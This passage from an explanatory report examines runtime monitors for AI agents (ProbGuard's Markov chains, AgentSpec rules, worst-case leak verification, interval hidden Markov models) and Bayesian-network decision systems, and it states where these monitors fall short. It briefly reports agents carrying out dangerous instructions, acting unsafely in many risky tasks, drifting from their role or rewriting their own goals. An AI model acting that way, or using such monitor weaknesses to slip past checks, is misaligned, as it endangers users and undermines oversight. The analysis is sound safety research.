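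Pr(pain given both) × Pr(pain given neither) ≤ Pr(pain given cancer only) × Pr(pain given artery disease only)

The first network violates this constraint because the left side, 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, is larger than the right side, 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175. The second network satisfies it, with 0.09 on the left and 0.525 on the right. Experts can agree on such a constraint before they estimate any exact probabilities.

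The penicillin network needs a simpler constraint, that an allergy never makes penicillin more probable. This constraint would catch a swap of the entries for infected patients with and without an allergy, but it would miss some errors that affect the monitor. If someone typed 0.5 instead of 0.05 for infected patients with an allergy, the network would still satisfy the constraint, because the entry for infected patients without one is 0.9. The monitor wouldn't flag the penicillin, because 0.5 isn't below its limit of 0.5.

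## How can a monitor warn before an agent does something unsafe?

The penicillin network checks one recommendation at a time. An AI agent, such as a household robot or a language model that operates a computer, takes many steps to complete a task, and each step can be acceptable even when the sequence ends badly. A robot might turn on the stove to cook dinner and then go to the front door to collect a parcel. Neither action breaks a rule, but the longer the robot stays away, the more likely a fire becomes. *SafetyDrift* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of tasks that involved a safety risk. The benchmark also showed that individually safe actions can add up to harm.

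A monitor for agents therefore has to estimate where a course of action is heading. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe one that works in four steps:

1. Experts choose *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". The list of answers at a given moment is the agent's abstract state. Researchers call this reduction state abstraction, because it drops everything else about the situation.
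2. Developers record the agent doing its tasks many times. A program translates each recording, or trace, into a sequence of abstract states.
3. The program counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state, and turns the counts into a Markov chain.
4. While the agent works, the monitor looks up its current state and calculates the probability that it will never reach a state that the experts have labelled unsafe. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

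### A chain for an unattended stove

In a Markov chain, the probability of each move depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. Here is a small chain with invented numbers, in which each row adds up to 1:

| Current state | Cook present next | Cook away next | Finished next | Fire next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook present | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cook away | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

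"Finished" and "fire" are final. Let p be the probability of an eventual fire when the cook is present, and a the same probability when the cook is away. Each equals the average of the risks in the possible next states:

p = 0.5p + 0.2a

a = 0.5p + 0.3a + 0.2

The first equation simplifies to p = 0.4a. Substituting this into the second gives a = 0.2a + 0.3a + 0.2, so a = 0.40 and p = 0.16. A fire can't break out in the next step while the cook is present, but there is a 16% chance that this dinner will end in one.

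The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.84 with the cook present and 0.60 with the cook away. If the household requires at least 0.7, the monitor warns as soon as the cook leaves, before anything burns. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would warn as soon as cooking starts, and with a threshold of 0.5, it would never warn before the fire. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.84 has the same effect as 0.7, because the chain has only two states in which a warning could help.

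How a warning affects the number of finished dinners depends on the response to it. The cook leaves the kitchen at least once during 40% of dinners. If the monitor turns off the stove and cancels dinner each time, fires fall from 16% to zero, but finished dinners fall from 84% to 60%, since most of the cancelled ones would have ended well. If the cook instead goes straight back to the kitchen after every warning, there are no fires and every dinner gets finished.

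### The label "unsafe"

The transition probabilities only describe what cooks do. The only judgement about what they should do is in the label "unsafe". If the household decides that leaving a lit stove unattended is itself unsafe, the numbers in the table stay the same, but the probability of staying safe with the cook present falls from 0.84 to 0.60. A threshold of 0.7 then triggers a warning at the start of every dinner.

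This monitor predicts a higher risk of fire if cooks leave the stove more often, whereas a purely descriptive monitor would treat that habit as normal once it was common. But the monitor can warn only about outcomes that somebody has labelled. For example, it won't warn about burglary if no state records that the robot has left the front door open.

### Learning the chain from recorded runs

Three predicates allow up to eight abstract states and ten allow 1,024, though experts can exclude impossible combinations. In Wang and colleagues' stove example, the robot made 184 recorded moves from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen", and 31 of them led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 0.17.

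Plain counting goes wrong when something possible has not happened yet. Suppose the records contain ten moves from "cook away", of which six were returns, four were further absences and none was a fire. The chain would then treat fire as impossible, and the monitor would never warn. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small constant α to each count, a method called Laplace smoothing:

Pr(i to j) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

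Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves possible from i. With α = 1, the three probabilities become 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13. If the row for "cook present" stays the same, the probability of an eventual fire once the cook has left is 0.19. The records contain no fire, so this risk comes entirely from the added constant. After 1,000 moves without a fire, the chance of one in the next step would be only 1 in 1,003.

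Experts define the valid moves in advance, and the program smooths only over those. For example, a crashed car can't reach its destination, so that move keeps a probability of zero no matter how few crashes the records contain.

The safety requirement, that the agent never enters an unsafe state on any possible path, is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A standard program called PRISM calculates the probability that the requirement holds, which for the stove means solving the two equations above. Because the chain stays fixed while the agent runs, the monitor can store the probability for every state in advance. Looking one up took less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states.

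Some rules have deadlines, which a chain without memory can't represent directly. For example, one traffic rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds after the light turns green, if nothing is in the way. Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the chain. It starts at 100 when the light turns green and drops by one every tenth of a second. The countdown stops if the car moves. If the countdown runs out, the combined model enters a "violation" state. The monitor calculates the probability of never reaching that state.

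### How many runs are enough?

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee about the accuracy of a learned chain. If the program collects enough traces, then

Pr( |learned probability of safety − true probability| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learned probability would be within ten percentage points of the true probability in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole data collection.

For a single probability estimated by plain counting, a standard bound requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) traces, which is 185 for these values of ε and δ. Wang and colleagues calculate that their driving chains need between 185 and 1,016. They used 30 per scenario in their experiments to test whether the monitor is useful with little data. By the same bound, 30 traces guarantee only an ε of about 0.25, so if the learned value is 0.70, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. The typical error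 is probably smaller because the bound is cautious, but the guarantee for the original ε and δ doesn't apply to the chains they tested.

A stronger form of the guarantee covers a whole family of safety requirements at once. It needs smoothing, and it can also need far more data because an agent may pass through the same state thousands of times, which lets tiny errors build up. Suppose that at each step a car stays in its current state with a probability of 0.9999, crashes with a probability of 0.00005, and arrives with a probability of 0.00005. It has a 50% chance of eventually crashing. If the estimates are 0.00009 for a crash and 0.00001 for an arrival, the chain predicts a 90% chance of a crash, although each estimate is off by only 0.00004.

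The household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the stronger guarantee. In the driving chains, errors can grow by a factor of at least ten million, and the data required increases with the square of that factor. Wang and colleagues therefore went back to plain counting for driving and gave up the stronger guarantee. As a result, a driving chain also assigns zero probability to any move missing from its traces.

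The guarantee assumes that the agent's next move depends only on its abstract state. The stove chain wrongly assigns the same fire risk to a cook who left a minute ago and one who left twenty minutes ago. Adding the predicate "away for at least ten minutes" would help. More data can't make up for a missing predicate, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting error.

### Tests in simulated traffic

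Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. They simulated seven situations in which the car would break a traffic rule or crash, and measured how many seconds in advance ProbGuard warned. They compared it with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close speeds, distances and other signals are to breaking a rule. The table gives REDriver's results at its strictest setting.

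| Violation | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Not stopping at a red light (1) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Not stopping at a red light (2) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Not stopping at a red light (3) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Collision (1) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
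| Collision (2) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Not holding back in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms on safe drives* | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

ProbGuard warned before every violation. Its longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe drives from six kinds of scenario, and its longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven situations, however, the warning came less than a second ahead. One came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

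With the threshold at 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two situations, later in three and at the same time in two. Since Wang and colleagues don't report REDriver's false alarms, it is unclear which monitor is better. ProbGuard's threshold is easier to interpret because it is always a probability, whereas REDriver has to use the same threshold for quantities as different as speed and distance.

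In some rows, ProbGuard's warning time is the same at all three thresholds, so the predicted probability of safety must have dropped from above 0.7 to below 0.3 in one step. This can happen when there are few states.

People can also read why the prediction changed. In a difficult left turn, the chain predicted a 47% risk of collision for a slow-moving car if nobody with right of way was ahead, and a 57% risk if another vehicle had priority. Wang and colleagues call such probabilities well calibrated, but they don't compare them with how often collisions followed. The false alarms at 0.5 are a reason to be cautious about that claim, because at some point in most of the safe drives, the chain put the chance of staying safe below 50%.

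### Tests on household tasks

The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. ProbGuard either halted the robot or added a warning to the model's prompt. The warning includes the safety rule, the current abstract state and the risky move with its probability. It is only advice, so its effect depends on how the language model responds.

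Without a monitor, the robot completed 59.38% of its tasks and behaved unsafely in 40.63%. These figures add up to 100%, so apparently every run ended in either completion or unsafe behaviour. With a monitor, many runs ended in neither, mostly because the monitor had halted them. The last column of the table, which is calculated from the other figures, shows what the unsafe rate would be if the same share of runs were ended at random.

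| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Halt, threshold 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 31.7% |
| Halt, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 25.4% |
| Halt, threshold 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 10.4% |
| Halt, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| Warn, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 25.1% |

Halting at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. Much of the reduction came from stopping almost every run. Stopping runs at random would have reduced unsafe behaviour by 87%, though with even fewer completed tasks. At a threshold of 0.3, halting was hardly better than random stopping.

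Warnings worked much better. They reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion, because the agent could often correct its course after a warning and finish the task. Still, about one run in seven remained unsafe, which would be far too many in a real home.

There is little independent evidence on such monitors. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that none of the studies it included uses PRISM-style probabilistic methods to check the plans of language-model agents. It mentions AgentGuard, which, unlike ProbGuard, learns its model while the agent runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from recorded runs within milliseconds and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. This supports the assumption that a short list of states can capture much of an agent's behaviour.

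### Monitors with hand-written rules

Many agent monitors contain no probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing rules with three parts:

- *Trigger.* The robot is about to pour a liquid.
- *Check.* The target isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.
- *Enforcement.* The monitor stops the robot.

Other rules trigger a request for the user's permission, a fixed action or an instruction to the language model to reconsider. For example, a rule can require confirmation before an agent transfers money to anyone outside the family. Each rule is easy to read, and a person can predict exactly when it will apply.

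On household tasks in ten categories of hazard, the unmonitored robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none, and its completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. These results look much better than ProbGuard's, but the researchers had written AgentSpec's rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. When OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the household rules from a few examples, they caught only 71% of the hazards. That figure is probably a better guide to how well AgentSpec would catch hazards that nobody has described in advance.

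The *ProbGuard* paper compares its monitor directly with AgentSpec, but reports only that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens because it rejected dangerous plans earlier. It gives no side-by-side figures for unsafe behaviour. The paper also criticises AgentSpec for needing hand-written rules. ProbGuard needs less manual work, but experts still have to choose the predicates, the valid moves and the unsafe states. Specifying these took about 200 lines of code for the household robot and 250 for the car.

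A rule can also trigger before harm occurs, if its author knows what usually precedes it. One of AgentSpec's rules makes a car keep more distance once the vehicle in front is within ten metres. In the stove example, the rule "warn if the cook leaves while the stove is on" produces the same warnings as the chain with a threshold of 0.7. The chain is more useful when there are dozens of states and nobody can tell by looking which ones tend to lead to harm.

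Rules and chains can both miss harm that has no simple description. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) replays recorded agent runs through three default AgentSpec rules, which cover deleting files, sending data to outside websites and opening system files. The rules don't cover the failures it studies, such as an agent drifting from its role or rewriting its own goal. A chain would miss these too, unless somebody found a way for a computer to check a predicate such as "has rewritten its goal".

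### When the facts are uncertain

AgentSpec and ProbGuard treat every predicate as true or false, but a monitor may have to rely on a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose an agent wants to send a summary of two messages to an outside service, and a classifier puts the probability that each contains company secrets at 0.45 and 0.25, respectively. A rule that counts a message as secret only above 0.5 would flag neither. If the two events are independent, the probability that at least one message contains secrets is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59.

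In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep such probabilities and combine them over the agent's whole history. They don't assume that errors are independent, because that assumption can make a risk look too small. For example, if a redaction tool misses 10% of secrets, running it twice could still leave 10%, because it will probably overlook the same secrets again. Assuming independence would give an estimate of only 1%.

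In the main example, an agent redacts secrets from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to another company. The probability is 0.9 that file A is sensitive, 0.2 that file B is sensitive, and 0.1 that the redaction fails. The message leaks sensitive information if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

| | Assuming independence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
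| A is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |
| The message leaks something | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, and B is never sensitive when it fails. A company policy that blocks any message with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the calculation that assumes independence.

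An exact worst-case calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and each additional fact doubles their number. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that it never underestimates the worst case:

exact worst-case risk ≤ estimated risk

If the estimate is below the limit, the exact worst-case risk is too. The monitor may block some harmless actions, but it never allows an action that the exact calculation would block.

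Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested this on 197 sequences of computer commands and 377 recorded agent runs, with risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their method caught every violation, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were violations. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the violations in the command sequences. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

But a "violation" in this test was any action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, whether or not a secret leaked. The researchers also generated the classifier probabilities at random and left out longer runs, for which they couldn't calculate the exact risk. The results therefore show that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but they don't measure how many leaks it would prevent.

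The worst case is also least useful in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. A monitor that uses the worst case would block nearly everything such an agent tries to send, unless someone supplies information about how the files are related. Someone also has to specify what every command does to sensitive data, which is difficult if the agent writes its own programs. And the guarantee assumes that attackers can't make the detectors fail more often, although they may write some of the text that the detectors read.

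This method calculates the risk of the agent's next action. ProbGuard predicts risk further ahead but assumes the current state is certain. A monitor could predict further ahead and also account for uncertainty about the current state by averaging the risk over the possible states. If a camera in the kitchen gives an 80% probability that the cook is present, the risk of an eventual fire is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.208. The probability of staying safe is then about 0.79, so a monitor that warns when this probability falls below 0.7 wouldn't warn. It would warn if the probability that the cook is present fell below about 42%.

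## Can a Bayesian network do the reasoning and leave the language model to read and write?

The monitors described so far check conclusions that an opaque system has already reached. Designers can instead have the readable model draw the conclusion. Leonelli proposed this approach, called the Glassbox Framework, in June 2026 for decisions such as who qualifies for a state benefit. A language model extracts the facts from the documents, a Bayesian network calculates what follows from them, and a language model puts the result into words.

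Leonelli's premise is that Rudin's advice to use interpretable models no longer fits many fields, because a simple model can't do a language model's work. A simple model can't read an applicant's letters, but it can reason about the facts extracted from them, because those facts form a small table and readable models handle tables well. So the framework follows Rudin's advice for the reasoning and uses a language model only for the reading. A concept bottleneck divides the work the same way.

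Language models also seem poor at the reasoning step. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how the models revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates, and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability. A Bayesian network always follows the rule, although its answers are only as accurate as the probabilities in its tables.

### Governance, inference and accountability

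The framework has three layers:

- *Governance.* Experts, legal authorities or auditors choose the network's variables, arrows and starting probabilities. They also decide who may change the network later and how affected people will hear about it.
- *Inference.* The language model proposes a value for each variable, and the network checks whether the values fit together. If they don't, the program sends the language model back to the relevant passages with a narrower question. Once the values fit, the network calculates the probability of the outcome.
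- *Accountability.* The office keeps a record of every extracted value and every calculation, so an applicant can appeal against a particular step. If the same clash keeps appearing in the records, the network may need revision.

To save work, the program uses only the part of the network that matters for a case. But if the language model overlooked every mention of income, and the program then dropped the income variable as irrelevant, nothing would remain to reveal the mistake. Leonelli therefore starts every benefit case with employment, income, residency and contributions. The program may remove any other variable only if, according to the network, it makes no difference to the rest.

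### An unemployed applicant with an unclear income

Leonelli illustrates the loop with a hypothetical application for a benefit:

| Variable | Language model's extraction | Network's check | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed, high confidence | Coherent | 0.91 |
| Income, first reading | Unclear, low confidence | Flag | – |
| Residency | Confirmed | Coherent | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months | Coherent | 0.88 |
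| Income, second reading | None | Coherent | 0.83 |
| *Eligibility* | – | – | 0.87 |

An arrow runs from employment to income, because unemployed people are less likely to have a regular income. On the first reading, the language model found that the applicant was unemployed but also found weak signs of regular income. The network flagged the conflict, and the program then asked the language model to reread only the income evidence, such as bank statements and freelance contracts. This time it found no income, and the resulting probability of eligibility was 0.87.

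Leonelli doesn't specify how to measure a clash, but Jensen's conflict measure could do it. Suppose 70% of applicants are unemployed, and 5% of them and 90% of the others have a regular income. Overall, 30.5% of applicants have a regular income, and 3.5% are unemployed and have one. The conflict between being unemployed and having a regular income is log[(0.7 × 0.305) / 0.035], or about 1.8, well above the usual threshold of zero.

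The trace is only an illustration. Leonelli says the system has not been built, and nobody seems to have published an implementation since. The example has no probability tables, so a reader can't recalculate the 0.87. If the law required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed that of the least probable condition, which is 0.83. So 0.87 is possible only if some applicants can qualify without meeting every condition, and the example doesn't mention such a rule.

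An office would still have to turn 0.87 into a decision. Of 1,000 applicants with this probability, about 870 would be entitled to the benefit and 130 would not. The office could pay all of them, or ask each for another document first. The choice depends on how the office weighs wrongful payments against delays for people in need, so the network can't settle it.

If the trace records 18 months of contributions and the applicant has proof of 24, she can point to the error, and the program can recalculate the result. A post-hoc explanation can't reliably offer her this.

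The second reading happens only if the extracted facts look odd together, so it can miss errors that are consistent with each other. If the language model mistakenly finds a steady job and a steady income in the file of someone who has neither, the two facts fit and the model doesn't reread the file. The loop can also remove a true fact. Some unemployed people have a regular income, for instance from renting out a room, but a language model that has to reread the evidence until the facts fit may report that they have none.

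### Virtual evidence

If the program entered "unemployed" into the network as a certain fact, any misreading would go straight into the result. Leonelli proposes using virtual evidence instead, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for uncertain observations. The program enters a likelihood ratio, which states how much more often the language model makes this report when it is true than when it is false:

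likelihood ratio = Pr(report given true) / Pr(report given false)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p). Suppose the language model outputs "enough contributions" for 90% of the applicants who have them and for 10% of those who don't. That output multiplies the odds that an applicant has enough contributions by 90/10, or 9. If 60% of similar applicants have enough, the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of 0.93. If only 10% do, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1, a probability of 0.50.

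The lower result is sensible because the language model makes reading errors. Among 1,000 applicants from the second group, 100 have enough contributions. The language model correctly reports this for 90 of them, but it also reports enough contributions for 90 of the other 900, so half of its reports of enough contributions are wrong.

But the damping harms the 90 applicants whose files the language model read correctly. They have paid enough and their documents show it, yet the network gives them only 0.50, while an applicant from the first group with the same documents gets 0.93. The network can't distinguish a misread file from an unusual life, so it discounts the evidence in both cases.

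People with unusual histories would have to supply more proof. A second, independent document with a ratio of 9 would raise their probability from 0.50 to 0.90. Rereading the first document would not have the same effect, because the language model might repeat its mistake. If the groups differ by age or country of birth, the office would in effect demand more evidence from some groups than from others.

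Damping also fails against extreme confidence, although Leonelli expects the network to limit the effect of a language model's sudden overconfidence. If the program uses a stated confidence of 99.9% without adjustment, the likelihood ratio is 999, and a prior of 0.10 rises to 0.99.

### A test on simulated patients

*Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (Rabaey, Tench and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on 10,000 artificial patient records, each with a table of facts and a doctor's note. Small neural classifiers, rather than a large language model, looked for five symptoms in the notes. A Bayesian network with a graph from an expert then combined the classifiers' results with the table.

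The researchers converted a classifier's probability p into the ratio p / (1 − p). In their example, a classifier gives a probability of 80% to something that has a prior of 0.3. The ratio is 4, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.63.

The next table gives Brier scores for pain after training on 8,000 records. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, so lower is better.

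| Patients | Classifier alone | With virtual evidence | With consistency node added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, mentioned in the note | 0.0706 | 0.0931 | 0.0885 |
| Pain, not mentioned | 0.8674 | 0.9092 | 0.8679 |
| No pain, mentioned | 0.0066 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |
| No pain, not mentioned | 0.0081 | 0.0039 | 0.0049 |
| *All patients* | 0.0383 | 0.0385 | 0.0377 |

Virtual evidence more than halved the error for patients without pain, who were the majority, but increased it by about a third for patients whose note recorded pain. The overall score hardly changed, although the ranking of patients by their probability of pain improved.

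Patients whose notes left out their pain were the hardest. The network alone, which saw only the table, scored 0.5954 on them, much better than any of the combinations. The classifiers had learned that patients almost never have a symptom that their note doesn't mention, and their confident predictions outweighed the network's. Rabaey and colleagues call this the "fatal weakness" of virtual evidence. They partly fixed the problem by adding a consistency node, an extra table that records how often the network and the classifier were each right when they disagreed.

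The formula for the ratio may also have caused some of the damage. A classifier trained on ordinary patients already accounts for how rare pain is, and the network then accounts for it again. Suppose 10% of patients have pain, and a certain note is nine times as likely to describe a patient with pain as one without. The correct probability of pain given the note is 0.50, and a good classifier would report it. But p / (1 − p) is then 1, so the network would leave the probability at 0.10. Dividing this ratio by the classifier's prior odds of 1/9 would give the correct ratio of 9.

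The network was more useful when information was missing. When the researchers deleted each sentence about a symptom with a probability of 50%, virtual evidence raised average precision, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.752 to 0.787 for pain, compared with a rise from 0.861 to 0.883 on the full notes. These results are probably optimistic because the expert's graph exactly matched the process that generated the artificial patients.

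### Unsolved steps

Leonelli calls the translation from language to variables the most uncertain part of the framework. Applicants can state that they have no job, imply it, or submit bank statements that suggest it. One phrase can also point to several variables. "I help out in my brother's shop" might be about employment, income or neither. Some legal concepts don't fit into a yes-or-no variable. The extraction can even fail so consistently that a condition looks more probable when the text doesn't mention it. Inspecting the network would not reveal this error, because it occurs when the language model extracts the variables from the text.

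Valid likelihood ratios are also hard to obtain. A language model's internal probabilities describe which word is likely to come next, not whether an applicant is unemployed. Even a model whose stated confidence matched its accuracy would not supply valid ratios, as the pain example shows. An office could estimate the ratios by running the language model on old files with verified facts. It would need enough files for every variable and would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

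There is also no rule for when the program should stop rereading a file. If the standard of coherence is too strict, the program may never stop, and if it is too lenient, contradictions end up in the result. An office could set a limit of three readings and then give the case to an employee, but somebody would still have to decide how much contradiction to accept.

The final step carries a smaller risk. The language model that writes the decision letter could misstate the result, much as the rationales in the medication-safety test did not match the answers, but here a reader can compare the letter with the recorded trace.

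### Tested combinations of language models and probabilistic models

*BIRD* (2024) divides the work in a similar way. It uses a language model to propose relevant factors and a Bayesian network to combine them, and reports probabilities 30% better than those the language model gave by itself.

Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, extended this approach. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes many arguments for and against two possible outcomes. The program extracts the factors they mention and groups them by theme.
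2. For a new case, the language model votes several times on which factors apply.
3. It estimates how strongly each factor supports each outcome.
4. Two networks combine the estimates, and the program averages their results. One network treats the factors as independent, and the other links related factors through a shared hidden cause.

In the main test, each method received two facts that favoured the same outcome and had to judge which favoured it more, or whether both favoured it equally. For example, heavy rain and a flat tyre are both reasons to take the bus instead of cycling. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. Every method except guessing used the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B.

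| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| Language model reasons in writing, then states a probability | 0.311 |
| Language model states a probability directly | 0.470 |
| BIRD, original version | 0.421 |
| BIRD, forced to find at least one factor | 0.526 |
| ANCHOR | 0.606 |

The original version of BIRD scored below the language model's own estimates, partly because it found no matching factor in about 12% of cases. ANCHOR did clearly better than both but was still far from reliable. Its advantage was smaller when the task was only to choose the more plausible of two outcomes. On one set of everyday planning problems, ANCHOR was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the same language model when it reasoned in writing and answered directly, and 85.0% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the differences may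 not hold for current ones.

ANCHOR also lacks the governance that Leonelli considers essential. The language model generates the factors, chooses the network's structure and supplies its probabilities, so no authority has approved the reasoning, though a reader can inspect it. Qiu and colleagues warn that biases and invented structures can pass from the language model into the network, and recommend human oversight. Their program also enters the selected factors as facts, not as virtual evidence.

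*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) takes the graph from an existing network and uses the language model only to estimate the entries in its probability tables. The researchers then adjust these estimates with data. The estimates improved the tables even when there was plenty of data. This would suit Leonelli's governance layer better, because experts could approve the graph and review the estimates one by one.

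Other researchers use probabilistic programs, which make random choices and are run to calculate probabilities. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) lists projects in which language models write such programs in at least four specialised languages. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model identifies the hidden factors in a situation and writes a probabilistic program, which is run to get the answer. The researchers treat these answers as correct when they train a language model. Training may improve the model's judgement, but it moves the reasoning from a readable program back into an opaque model.

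### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, an eligibility system like Leonelli's would count as high-risk under the AI Act. This category includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits on behalf of public authorities, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The European Commission gives examples of systems outside the category, such as one that only recommends which employee should assess an application. The framework's language model only extracts facts, but it is part of a system that evaluates eligibility, so that exclusion presumably wouldn't apply.

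Providers of high-risk systems need technical documentation, quality management and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using these systems must ensure that competent people oversee them. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers must keep monitoring a system after its release. None of these duties requires a Bayesian network. Leonelli argues that the Act's rules on transparency and human oversight implicitly require decisions that people can contest, but acknowledges that the Act doesn't say how to govern a network of this kind.

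*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. Systems already in use by then are normally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office would therefore have almost three years to comply if it introduced a system in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, but would have to comply from the first day if it introduced the system in January 2028.

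## What happens when the reference model is wrong or incomplete?

A monitor can calculate perfectly and still fail because its reference model is wrong. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) has an example that shows why even a mathematical proof doesn't rule this out. A car's sensor recognises a dry road, but it reads "icy" both on ice and off the road. After a dry reading and one icy one, the model gives a 10% probability that the car has left the road. After a second icy reading, the car is either still on the ice (0.225) or off the road (0.325), so the risk is 0.325 / 0.55, or 59%. If the acceptable risk is 25%, the monitor should raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row, and a program can prove this rule correct under the model for sequences of up to three readings. In larger examples, the program proved monitors correct for as many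 as 10²² sequences.

All these proofs assume the model's probabilities are correct. If the car had worn tyres and the risk after one icy reading was really 30%, the proof would still be valid, but the monitor would give no warning.

### Wrong probabilities

The car model is a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states the monitor has to infer from readings. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) replace each of its transition probabilities with a range. The resulting interval hidden Markov model represents every ordinary model whose probabilities lie within the ranges, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any of them gives.

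In the stove example, when the cook is away, the probability that the cook returns in the next step is 0.5 and the probability that a fire breaks out is 0.2. Suppose the household knows only that the probability of fire is between 0.1 and 0.3, and that the two probabilities still add up to 0.7.

| Fire in the next step | Cook returns in the next step | Risk of an eventual fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
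| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 (outside the range) | 0.3 | 0.69 |

The monitor reports 0.56 as the highest possible risk. This is too high if the true probability of fire is 0.2, which is a cautious error, but too low if the true probability is 0.4. Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never underestimates the risk if the true system lies within the ranges, but their proof doesn't cover systems outside them.

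Their program learns the ranges from recorded runs. It starts with a very wide range for each move and treats it as if it came from n earlier observations. If the system then visits a state N times and makes the move k times, each limit changes as follows:

new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N)

Suppose the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and n is 5. After 100 visits and 20 moves, the range is 0.19 to 0.24. After five visits and no moves, it is 0.005 to 0.495. In the second case, plain counting would set the probability of a move to zero, whereas the interval model allows a probability of nearly one half.

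If the model has the right states, the ranges approach the true probabilities as the records grow, but they can be too narrow when there are few records. With the settings above and a true probability of 0.2, the range after 100 visits contains 0.2 only if the number of moves is between 17 and 20, which happens about 37% of the time. A larger n would widen the ranges but cause more false alarms.

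Frequently visited states soon get narrow ranges, while rare ones stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore use conformance testing to decide where to collect more data:

1. The program takes a sample of observed sequences and calculates the highest and lowest risk that the interval model allows for each.
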